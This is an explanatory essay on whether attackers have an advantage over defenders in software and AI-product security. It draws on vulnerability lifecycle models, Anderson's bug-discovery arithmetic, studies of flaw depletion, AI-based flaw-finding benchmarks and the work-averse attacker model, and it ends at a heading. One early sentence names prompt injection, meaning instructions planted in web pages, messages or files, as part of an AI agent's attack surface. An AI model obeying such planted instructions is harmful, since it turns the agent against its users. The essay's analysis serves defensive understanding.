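# Asymmetry between attackers and defenders in securing new software and AI products

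## What attackers and defenders do, and four advantages claimed for attackers

In computer security, the asymmetry between attackers and defenders is the claim that breaking into a system is easier than protecting it. On the usual account, an attacker needs only one flaw, can look for flaws that nobody else knows about, and can choose when to attack. A defender has to guard the whole system all the time, and mostly repairs flaws that have already been reported. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) cites a 1991 US National Research Council report that already put the advantage "heavily to the attacker". People now make the claim most often about new products, especially AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools) and AI platforms (software for building, connecting or running models and agents).

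Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, counts governments, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders among attackers. Defenders include at least the maker, who writes and repairs the product, and the operator, who runs it and has to install the repairs. Often the operator gets the maker's code through a third company that has built it into its own product.

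### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect that someone can use to make a product do something its owner does not allow. One well-documented vulnerability was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. Developers had built the library into millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. The flaw was in a feature that let Log4j look up data through JNDI, a Java directory interface. If an attacker could get certain text into a log, such as by typing it into a login box, the program might fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

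A product's attack surface is every point where an outsider can send input to it or act on it. With Log4j, that meant any field whose contents a program logged, and few operators could have listed all such fields. An AI agent's attack surface includes the web pages, messages and files it reads, because an attacker can plant instructions in them for the model to follow (prompt injection).

A programmer introduces a flaw, and it becomes dangerous when the product ships. Years may pass before a tester at the maker, an outside researcher, or an attacker finds it. *PACE* (2013), a paper on picking security news out of text, describes what a researcher can do next. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes details as they become available. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and holds back the remaining details. The finder may also tell nobody, in which case the maker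 and the public learn of the flaw only when someone uses it in an attack or a second person finds it independently.

The Log4j flaw went through coordinated disclosure. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the library, on 24 November 2021, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks*. It became public in December, which made it a known flaw, meaning one that somebody has publicly reported. Known flaws usually have an entry in the CVE catalogue, the shared public list of vulnerabilities, where the Log4j flaw is listed as CVE-2021-44228.

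A patch is a change to a product that removes a vulnerability, and it protects users only once it is installed. For this reason, *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* treats "fix ready" and "fix deployed" as separate events. It comes from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps makers and researchers handle reports. The gap between the two events depends on how the product reaches its users. The maker of an online service can install the fix itself, without announcing anything. Customers who run software on their own machines must first hear that a fix exists. Until then, an operator can use what a draft glossary from NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, calls a mitigation, which is an action that makes exploitation less likely or less harmful, such as switching off the faulty feature.

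Log4j was hard to patch because every company that had built the library into its own software had to adopt Apache's corrected version. Industrial Cyber reported that the Board called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain for years, perhaps for a decade or longer.

A patch does not always end the problem. On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for web pages, disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-55182) that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. According to CMS Critic, Amazon's security teams saw groups linked to the Chinese state trying to use it that same day. Eight days later React (2025) announced further flaws in the same packages. These also affected the versions that fixed the original flaw, so operators who had already patched had to upgrade again. The React developers said this is common because a critical flaw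 leads people to examine the surrounding code more closely.

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. CERT/CC distinguishes publishing an exploit from attacking someone with it, because an attacker may keep an exploit private for years and a published exploit may never be used to harm anyone. Confusing the two distorted the first measurement in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), where 40% of the exploitation dates were actually publication dates that one data source had recorded as exploitation.

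A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone exploits it. It can also be a publicly known flaw. If a researcher publishes the details before the maker has a fix, an attack on the flaw still counts as a zero-day attack.

Exploitation can come at any point after the product ships. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* models this with six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks. These events have 720 possible orders, but the maker must know of a flaw before it can have a fix ready, and the fix must be ready before anyone can deploy it, which leaves 120. The model also assumes that the maker learns of a flaw either before the public does or immediately after, and that publishing an exploit immediately informs the public of the flaw.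 These assumptions reduce the number to 70. The model does not restrict when attacks are observed, so they come first in 13 of the 70 orders and last in another 13. These counts do not measure how often each order occurs in practice.

Finding that out is hard. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's incident response centre, took 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation as of 3 November 2026 and looked for dated public evidence of each stage. They could date the disclosure for 98% of the flaws and a patch for 15.7%. They found no public record of when a maker first heard about a flaw. Nobody publishes the date a programmer introduced a flaw, and the date a patch was installed is private to each organisation. For 59 flaws, the patch evidence came after the exploitation evidence, by a median of 7.6 days. This is a gap between records, because for 50 of the 59 the exploitation date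 is the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attacks had started at some unknown earlier time.

### Four principles from a programmers' manual

The second edition of *Writing Secure Code*, by the Microsoft security specialists Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, lists four principles under the heading "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma". Microsoft Press published it in December 2002, and the wording still appears in the table of contents that O'Reilly publishes. Lecturers still use the list. Everts, for example, reproduced all of it on a slide about why security is so hard in *Why security (engineering)?*, a computer science lecture at the University of Twente. We can call the four advantages coverage, knowledge, timing and constraint.

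Coverage comes from the principle "The defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point." The security researcher Ross Anderson turned this into a counting argument about flaws in 2001. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on advanced AI, argues that an adversary needs only one overlooked vulnerability in infrastructure that operators cannot easily take down for repairs, while the defender has to patch them all. Coverage is a real advantage only if a break at one point is enough for the attacker's purpose and the attacker finds that point before the defender closes it. Lohn notes that an attacker who needs only one successful campaign may still have to get past a series of defences within that campaign.

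The principle behind the advantage of knowledge is that a defender can defend only against known attacks, while an attacker can probe for unknown vulnerabilities. It would hold if nothing a defender does in advance could stop or limit an attack through an unreported flaw, and if attackers could find and use such flaws without spending more money or effort than they are willing to. The computer scientist Fred Cohen particularly disliked this principle. In a review of *Writing Secure Code*, Cohen (2003) called it an excellent example of why one needs a design basis, an engineer's term for a stated set of conditions that a structure must withstand. An engineer can design a bridge for a given wind speed without knowing which storm will bring it. The book's own advice is also hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the principle. Its chapter headings include advice to minimise the attack surface,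 give each program as few privileges as possible and plan on failure, all of which can help against a flaw that nobody has found.

The timing advantage is the claim that the defender "must be constantly vigilant" while the attacker can "strike at will". This matters only if the attacker loses little by waiting and the defender's protection varies enough over time to make some moments much better for an attack than others. Lohn's examples of such moments are a cold spell, when a power cut does the most harm, and the days after somebody discloses a new flaw, when many targets are weaker than usual. Some attackers have less freedom than the claim suggests. For example, an intrusion meant to support a ground invasion has to work on the day of the invasion.

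The remaining principle, that the defender must play by the rules and the attacker can play dirty, is the vaguest of the four, and Cohen asked which rules it meant. Laws are one obvious example, since a company may not break into its attacker's computers to stop an intrusion. Lohn describes other constraints that probably matter more from day to day. Defenders have to keep their systems running, so they cannot restart them whenever a patch arrives. A bad update can also do as much damage as an attack, as in 2024, when a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Defenders also need approval to buy tools, wipe a machine or kill a process. Such rules would give attackers an advantage if they slowed or weakened the defence enough to change results, and if attackers faced no comparable burden. Attackers do risk arrest and retaliation, which Lohn counts as disadvantages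 for them.

### Task, cost and outcome

The four principles describe how the jobs of attackers and defenders differ. The claims that attack is cheaper and that attackers usually win need separate evidence, although people often infer them from these principles.

Attackers and defenders clearly do different kinds of work. Lohn gives the example of keeping a hidden foothold in a running program, which is a different job from noticing the foothold and removing it. Lohn collected from the literature nine arguments that such differences favor attackers and nine that they favor defenders. For example, defenders decide how their networks are laid out, can watch everything that happens on them, and can keep backups so that a successful attack does less harm. Lohn declined to weigh the two lists against each other, and comparing their lengths would mean little, since one difference may matter more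 than the other seventeen combined.

Cost is a question about quantities, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define it exactly. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and F(A, D) the degree of success the attacker can then expect. There are two ways to measure the balance:

- Fix a level of success, find the smallest A that reaches it against a given D, and divide D by that A. A larger result means an easier attack. If a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker needs $3 million to succeed, the ratio is one third.
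- Fix the ratio of the two investments instead, and ask how much success the attacker can expect at that ratio.

Either answer may change with the amount the defender spends. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, overcoming $2 million of defense won't necessarily take $6 million. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, a wall along half a border does little good because attackers can walk around the end, so the money that completes the wall buys far more protection than the money that began it. A claim that attack is cheaper therefore needs a spending level and a definition of success. Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave the benefit of moving first out of their measure, so a cost ratio does not settle the claim about timing.

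Even a correct cost ratio leaves out what each side stands to gain. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell, argues in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) for comparing each side's benefits minus its costs. Slayton's test case is Stuxnet, the US and Israeli operation that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the programme back by fewer than three months, but both sides valued the programme so highly that each could consider its spending worthwhile. It is doubtful how far this applies to everyday software, and Healey compares drawing general lessons from Stuxnet to studying the car industry through Rolls-Royce.

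Total spending doesn't show which side has the advantage either. Defenders as a group seem to spend far more than attackers, and some writers read this as proof that attack is cheap, but defenders' spending may also be making serious damage rarer than it would otherwise be. Lohn also points out that estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million.

Outcomes in practice also depend on whether defenders invest in security and how many attackers there are. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, observe that most theory about the balance between attackers and defenders assumes that defenders respond to threats by investing, but many do not. In a British government survey that they cite, 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, and 40% had adopted two-factor login. A successful attack on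 a business without such protections is little evidence of how hard it is to breach one that invests in defence. Murphy and Stone also argue that a shortage of skilled labour, more than any lack of weak targets, has limited the number of attacks, so a firm could be easy to break into and still go years without trouble. They expect AI to remove much of that protection by lowering the cost of each attack.

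The outcome also depends on how many systems one counts. Healey separates the defence of one system from the contest between all attackers and all defenders on the internet. An operator with a single copy of Log4j only had to install the patch. Thousands of organisations had to find and patch the tens of millions of other copies, and many did not know they had one.

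## Why more testing may still miss the flaw an attacker finds

Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* quantifies how much harder it is for a defender to guard every point than for an attacker to pick one. By its figures, a defender can do ten thousand times as much testing as an attacker and still almost certainly miss the bug that the attacker finds.

### Anderson's arithmetic

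Suppose a large product such as Windows 2000 contains 1 million bugs, and a tester needs 1 billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer that holds a list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of staff with PhDs, commercial evaluation laboratories and an information-sharing deal with allied governments. In total, Brian benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

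The argument makes four more assumptions. Paddy and Brian find bugs at random, so what Paddy finds doesn't affect what Brian finds. All bugs are equally hard to find. Paddy can use any bug, so every bug counts as a vulnerability (Anderson relaxes this later). Any bug Brian finds is fixed immediately.

In any one hour, a tester has a one in a billion chance of finding a given bug. The chance of having found it after t hours is

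P = 1 − exp(−t/θ)

where θ is the mean time to discovery, here 10⁹ hours. For Brian this gives:

| Hours of testing | Years of Brian's work | Chance of having found a given bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 1 | about 1% |
| 10⁸ | 10 | 9.5% |
| 10⁹ | 100 | 63% |
| 10¹⁰ | 1,000 | 99.995% |

The product has a million bugs, and Paddy, the attacker, finds about one a year in his 1,000 hours of testing. Brian, the defender, finds about 10,000, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1%.

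Anderson instead printed 100,000 bugs for Brian and a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's. Those figures would be about right if Brian had 100 million hours a year, but they do not follow from the stated premises, and they make the argument look weaker than it is. Anderson also wrote that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, but the formula gives a probability of 9.5%. By then Paddy has about ten bugs, and Brian can expect to have found about one of them. Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding any given bug.

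### When both sides search more

Cheap automated search could multiply everybody's testing. Anderson did not work out that case, but it can be calculated from his premises. If Paddy and Brian each test for k times as many hours, Paddy finds about k bugs a year, and Brian misses each of them with probability exp(−k/100). The expected number of bugs that only Paddy knows after a year is therefore about k × exp(−k/100).

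| k | Bugs Paddy finds | Chance that Brian missed each | Bugs only Paddy knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.7% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

When both sides multiply their testing by k, Paddy benefits at first, because the number of bugs he finds grows in proportion to k and Brian still misses most of them. Paddy's advantage peaks at k = 100, when Brian tests for a billion hours a year, the mean time to find a particular bug. Beyond that, Brian removes bugs faster than Paddy's finds grow, but Paddy is not worse off than when he started until k passes about 650. If only Brian's testing increased, a 300-fold increase would help him as much as a 1,000-fold increase on both sides.

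Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same rise and fall with a simpler model. If the attacker finds A of N flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N zero-days, until one side has found everything. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker's expected number of zero-days peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five, and drops to zero when each finds all ten. With Anderson's numbers, their formula gives a peak of 25 bugs at k = 50 and leaves Paddy with none at k = 100. Paddy runs out sooner in this model because neither searcher finds the same flaw twice, whereas Anderson's Brian tests at random and keeps finding bugs he has already found.

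Both calculations treat all flaws as equally hard to find, and much of the favorable result for Brian at high k depends on that assumption. Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, gives each bug its own rate of discovery. Testers find the easy bugs first, and the hard ones remain. In a large system, the chance that the next test hits a remaining bug then falls roughly as K/t, so doubling the testing only halves it. Here t is the amount of testing so far, and K depends on the quality of the original code.

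If the defender has tested for t hours and the attacker then tests for a much smaller number of hours, a, the attacker should find about aK/t bugs that the defender missed. Multiplying both a and t by the same factor leaves that number unchanged. So over the range where K/t holds, the defender gains only by doing a larger share of the searching. This model seems to me more realistic than a stock of identical bugs, since some flaws are much harder to find than others.

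A new search tool can still leave defenders worse off for a while. If it makes every bug k times easier to find, an attacker who gets it on the same day as the defender will find bugs that survived years of slower testing k times as fast as before. On the K/t model, the defender returns to the old position only after testing for about as many hours with the new tool as with the old one. Those hours may cost much less if a machine does the testing.

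### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Anderson assumed that different testers find different bugs. Ablon and Bogart (2017) checked this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, using information on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016 and given to the RAND Corporation. They tried to establish whether anyone else had since found the same flaws and made them public.

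Outsiders found and disclosed only a minority of the flaws in the stockpile. The share was about 5.7% in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years, treated as a single period. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group first found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

The 5.7% is the figure Anderson needed, the yearly chance that the rest of the world finds a flaw one attacker already has. It is higher than the 1% in the example. The average life of 6.9 years implies an even higher rate, about 13% a year if the chance of discovery is constant. The two figures need not match, because the 5.7% is a median of separate yearly counts. At either rate, an attacker who finds a flaw today can expect to have it for years.

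Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws, and use different methods, from people who publish their finds. Fuzzing, which uses one program to feed another huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, often finds different flaws from those a person finds by reading code. I would be careful about generalising from one group's collection, though. Exploits the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

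If attackers and defenders search with similar AI models, the flaws they find may overlap much more. The best evidence on this is *HoF-Bench*, by Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) at the security company AISLE. It tested whether ten small or inexpensive language models could find 95 publicly reported flaws that AISLE's own AI system had already found in eight open-source projects. Each model made four passes through the original code. Another model judged the reports and gave credit only if a report identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact.

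The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws. In the runs where the models first prepared a short security briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and all ten missed the same 11. If the models' results were independent, at these success rates we would expect fewer than one flaw to be found by all ten and fewer than one to be missed by all ten. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, and nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C.

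The test probably overstates the overlap in practice. Simecek and colleagues told each model which files to examine, whereas an attacker and a defender searching a whole codebase might start in different places. An AI system had also already found each of the flaws, so the sample leaves out those that AI systems tend to miss.

Even with that help, the same model did not find the same things every time. On average, one pass found 68% of what the model found in four. So if a defender scans a product once and finds nothing more, an attacker using the same model may still find something on the next run. Using different models helps a little. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes of the strongest.

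Garfinkel and Dafoe left open whether automated search will favour attackers or defenders in the short term. They noted that automated tools might make discoveries more alike, which in their analysis would favour the defender, because if both sides' tools find the same bugs, the attacker knows of fewer that the defender has missed. But the defender first has to run the tool and get the bugs fixed. Until then, overlap also means that several attackers may find the same unfixed flaw at about the same time.

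### Does fixing use up the stock?

If a product has enough flaws, removing some of them doesn't make the rest noticeably harder to find. Under Anderson's premises, a year of Brian's work removes 1% of the bugs, and the next year's search is almost as productive. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for signs in real data that flaws were running out and had trouble finding any.

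Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of reported vulnerabilities, to examine whether finding flaws depletes the supply left in software. The rate at which people found flaws did not decline significantly as any of four operating system releases aged, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, the rate clearly declined for only one of four years, 1999. The analysis most favourable to depletion gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion at all.

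Rescorla concluded that if the stock of flaws hardly shrinks, attackers will rarely rediscover one that a researcher has just found. Publishing that flaw with a patch gives attackers a new way into every machine whose owner is slow to install the patch, and does little to reduce the number of other flaws they can find. Rescorla suggested putting somewhat less effort into finding vulnerabilities and more into recovering from the ones people do find.

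The dates were the weak point because ICAT recorded which versions a flaw affected, not when a programmer introduced it, and the people reporting flaws often checked only recent versions. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter therefore went through the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. For each of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, they identified the release in which it first appeared.

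At least 61% of the lines in the final version predated the study, as did 62% of the reported flaws. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. The decline was still slow, since half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find. Based on a statistical model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period, which would leave about 40 in the code.

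I find this better evidence than Rescorla's, because the dates are better and the decline is large. It also shows that Anderson's model of a million identical bugs poorly describes at least one carefully maintained system, since reports could not have halved in under four years if testers were removing 1% of the bugs a year. But Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were searching, or how hard, so some of the decline may have come from people losing interest in old code. The estimate of 67.6% also covers only the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time, and a new method can find flaws that the older ones would never have reached.

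In the follow-up, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which covers a longer period, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 OpenBSD flaws from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. The number of flaws per line of code fell over time in both products, except for a small rise at OpenBSD release 5.6. Some of the decline results from the method, as Shi and colleagues partly acknowledge, because they could count only flaws found by 2020, and people had had much less time to find those in recent releases. Even with a conservative dating method, a tenth of the OpenBSD flaws had lasted more than 7.3 years before a patch appeared.

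### New code and unfixed bugs

Shi and colleagues found no steady improvement in newly written code. Its flaw density rose and fell sharply from one release to the next, so the products seem to have become safer mainly because people kept repairing the old code. Ozment and Schechter had found similar variation in OpenBSD. The code added in version 2.4, which included the OpenSSL encryption library, had 33 reported flaws per million lines, about four times as many as the original code, while the code added in version 2.8 had none.

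A maker who keeps adding code therefore keeps adding bugs. Anderson's later paper suggests that a product's dependability may level off when each round of new code adds about as many bugs as the last round of fixing removed. The faster the maker adds code, the lower that level is. A defender who searches faster does find each new bug sooner. In the example, Brian takes an average of 100 years to find a newly added bug when k = 1, and about five weeks when k = 1,000. Paddy can still find the bug first during those five weeks.

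The least realistic premise is that somebody fixes every bug immediately. Anderson joked that after ten years Brian would be sending Microsoft so many reports that the company would filter out his mail. The later paper cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them.

The good result at high k disappears if even a small share of bugs goes unfixed. Suppose that both sides search 1,000 times as much as in the original example, and that one in ten of the bugs Brian finds is never fixed. Paddy can then expect to find about 100 usable bugs instead of 0.05, because a tenth of the thousand bugs he finds are ones that Brian also found but nobody fixed. To bring that number back down to about one, where Paddy started, the maker would have to fix 99.9% of the bugs Brian finds.

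Several papers reach a similar view using different methods. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a stock of flaws that new code keeps refilling and a repair queue with limited capacity. It treats repair capacity, rather than discovery, as the limit on security once AI makes discovery fast. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) expects the shortage to move to the maintainers who review and release fixes, and a backlog of AI-found flaws has built up. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of attackers using a flaw can grow while it stays unpatched. Its calculation scales up AI for attackers and defenders by the same factor, as in the table above, and the defenders stay ahead only if they improve both patching and discovery.

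### Anderson's three escapes

Anderson's argument is about securing a product by finding and patching bugs one at a time. Anderson listed three ways a defender might hope to escape the attacker's advantage.

Most bugs may not matter for security. If only 1% of the million bugs are critical, Paddy working alone finds a useful one only every hundred years, so he needs 100 volunteers or a grey market where he can swap information with others. Anderson thought this made only a slight difference, and the arithmetic supports that. Paddy and his helpers now test for about 100,000 hours a year, which is still a hundredth of Brian's total. Brian's chance of knowing the bug they find is still 1%, because that chance does not depend on the number of bugs.

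The second is that one fix may remove many bugs. Anderson's example was the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than fits there. If half of the critical bugs are of this kind, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) might remove them all. Removing half of the bugs only doubles the time Paddy needs to find one, but removing 99% multiplies it by 100, and the fix also covers bugs that nobody has found. The later paper points out that similar bugs can also help attackers, who can write one test program and try it on many targets. It gives the example of the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. These processors drew little attention for years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

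There are still many flaws for this approach to remove. In the data Shi and colleagues collected, buffer overflows, which include stack overflows, were the most common type of flaw in Firefox and the second most common in OpenBSD. Removing whole classes of flaw is a matter of product design.

The third escape is to make the security-critical part so small that testers can find all the bugs in it. This changes the odds the most. Suppose the critical part is a thousandth of the product, with a thousandth of the bugs, and Paddy and Brian both spend all their time on it. Each hour of testing now covers that code a thousand times as thoroughly, so the mean time to find a given bug drops from a billion hours to a million. Paddy still finds about one bug a year. But Brian's ten million hours are now ten times the mean time to find a given bug, so the chance he has missed Paddy's bug is about 1 in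 22,000.

In 2001 Anderson did not expect makers of large platforms to adopt a small protected core any time soon, because it makes applications harder to write and a platform succeeds commercially by attracting developers. Windows NT already had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges or needed dangerously powerful system services.

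## Why defenders work on known flaws, and how often attackers use new ones

Few real defenders spend all their time looking for unreported bugs, as the defender Brian does in Anderson's example. A hospital that runs other companies' software rarely has the source code or the staff to search it, so its security team mostly installs patches for flaws that other people have found. This seems like a serious handicap under Howard and LeBlanc's principle that a defender can defend only against known attacks, but how serious it is depends on how often attackers use flaws that nobody has reported.

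### How an organisation manages vulnerabilities

Security teams find and fix known flaws through a routine called vulnerability management. A team first lists its machines and the software on them, with version numbers. A scanner checks that software against the CVE catalogue and reports the known flaws. The team ranks the flaws, patches the highest-ranked ones (or applies a mitigation if it cannot patch yet), and scans again to verify that the patches are in place. It then repeats the process, because the catalogue keeps growing. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, counted 48,196 new entries for 2025, about 132 a day.

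Mistakes in the inventory carry through to every later step. A team will not patch a copy of Log4j it does not know it has, and the missed copy will not make its reports look any worse. Google's analysts advise operators to keep a real-time inventory of all their assets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

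Defenders' routine suits known flaws because each one is already a defined task. A CVE entry has a number, usually a severity score and often a patch. A manager can assign it to an engineer with a deadline, count how many the team closed this month and show the list to an auditor.

Work against unknown flaws leaves no such record. Suppose a team spends a month dividing its network into sections, so that an intruder on one machine cannot reach the rest. If this works, an attack that would have stopped the whole company disables only one laptop, or the attacker gives up and nobody notices. The manager sees a month's wages spent and no incident, just as if nobody had attacked. Teams are also easier to blame for breaches through known flaws. A team that ignored a published patch for a year has little excuse, while a team hit by a zero-day can say that no patch existed. So security teams would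 have reasons to concentrate on known flaws even if unknown ones did more harm.

### Choosing what to patch first

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which lists flaws with evidence of exploitation, put the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. If that share applied to the flaws in a company's scan, a team that patched in random order would spend nearly all its time on flaws that attackers don't exploit.

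Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculated the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of the year, whatever their age, by the number of flaws published in the same six months. The ratio is therefore not the share of newly published flaws that were exploited, and it falls when publications surge, even if attackers exploit just as many flaws as before. It was 2.7% in late 2023. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous half-year, but the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

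By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year, about 1%, according to CyberScoop. The final share will be higher, because the first known attack on a flaw sometimes comes long after the flaw is published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 148 of the 495 newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, and 55 of those for more than four.

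So far, attackers do not seem to exploit AI-found flaws more often than others. Garrity checked 1,061 AI-found flaws against VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws and found 14 of them, or 1.3%, on it. Many of the 1,061 are recent, though, so attackers have had little time to use them.

Defenders have traditionally ranked flaws by severity, on a scale from 0 to 10 called CVSS. Severity is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites studies that found little correlation between the scores and recorded attacks. The score reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage that could do, but not how many people run the product or whether attackers already have something that works just as well.

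Some teams now rank flaws by evidence of exploitation instead. According to Garrity's summary, directive BOD 26-04 from the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends patching within as little as three days, depending on whether there is evidence of exploitation, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attack would give them, and whether the system is exposed to the public.

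Lists of exploited flaws are incomplete because somebody has to notice an attack before a flaw is listed, which is also too late to help the first victims. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on them through 61 of the 495 flaws. CISA's list of exploited flaws included only 12 of the 61, so an operator who patched only what CISA had listed would have left the other 49 open.

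### The work-averse attacker

Allodi and colleagues propose that mass attackers are "work-averse" and will not build a new exploit while the old ones still bring in enough. Much security advice assumes instead that attackers will sooner or later exploit any flaw they can. Mass attackers want as many machines as possible and do not much care whose. They seldom build their own tools and mostly get exploits from a shared pool, for example by renting them on underground markets. The model does not cover groups that pick a particular target and study it.

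It assumes that a reliable exploit costs a lot to build and almost nothing to keep in use, since attackers can automate the disguises that get it past antivirus software. An exploit loses value as owners patch. If a share θ of N machines has the flaw and owners patch at rate λ, then after time t the exploit still works on

N × θ × exp(−λt)

machines. Before adding another exploit, the attacker compares its cost with the income from the extra machines it would reach. For the time the attacker waits, Allodi and colleagues derive

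T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × N × Δθ]

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r the income per machine, Δθ the extra share of machines that the new exploit reaches, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. A costlier exploit means a longer wait. More income per machine, or more new machines, means a shorter one.

Three predictions follow:

- Mass attackers use one exploit per software version. A second flaw in the same version is on the same machines, so Δθ is zero and the work earns nothing extra.
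- They prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, because C is lower.
- They renew their exploits slowly. With discount rates that economists commonly use, the wait comes to at least 100 to 400 days.

The verbal argument is stronger than the formula, so the direction of the predictions is more believable than any particular number of days. In the profit function behind the formula, a new exploit adds the same income however far the old one has decayed. An attacker who simply maximised that profit would add the new exploit immediately or never. The formula gives a finite wait only because of an extra condition on marginal profit.

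To test whether attackers avoid work, Allodi and colleagues used data from Symantec's security software on more than a million computers whose owners had agreed to share it. They collected the data in July 2013, with up to three years of attacks per machine, and built 2.3 million records, each describing two successive attacks on the same kind of system. If attackers avoid work, the second attack should usually use the same flaw as the first, less often a different flaw in another version of the program, and least often a different flaw in the same version.

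Repeat attacks through the same flaw were the most common kind in all four categories of software. The rest of the predicted order held for plug-ins. Office programs had no attacks of the two rarer kinds, and for servers the frequencies of those two kinds were too close to rank. Internet Explorer went against the prediction, but only because of one pair of flaws in version 7. The second exploit was essentially the first one's code, rearranged and with new variable names, so it took almost no work to make. This exception fits the model, and it suggests what attackers might do if all exploits became that easy to make.

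Attackers were slow to replace their exploits. A second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days, and among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. In an earlier version of the paper, Allodi and colleagues estimated that complete replacement took three to four years.

The evidence that attackers prefer easy flaws is less direct, because the preference is inferred from how many machines were attacked. In the regressions, a second exploit of low complexity was associated with about 20% to 38% fewer attacked machines. Allodi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that easier exploits need fewer victims to be worth developing. That is possible, but the regressions explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of attacked machines.

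A more serious limit is that the data cannot show how many mass attackers used unknown flaws. Symantec's software recognised attacks by their signatures, and Allodi and colleagues could use a signature only if it matched a CVE entry, so an attack through an unreported flaw would not have appeared in the data. The study still gives good evidence that mass attackers were slow to move from one known flaw to the next.

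It also does not distinguish unwilling attackers from incapable ones, as Allodi and colleagues acknowledge. Perhaps only a few people could write reliable exploits, and they had no time to write more. Either way, an operator in 2013 could get a lot of protection by blocking the one exploit in circulation. That matters for factory control systems, which owners often cannot update but can put behind a filter. Both explanations imply that attackers will replace their exploits faster once exploits become easier to build.

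### Who uses zero-days

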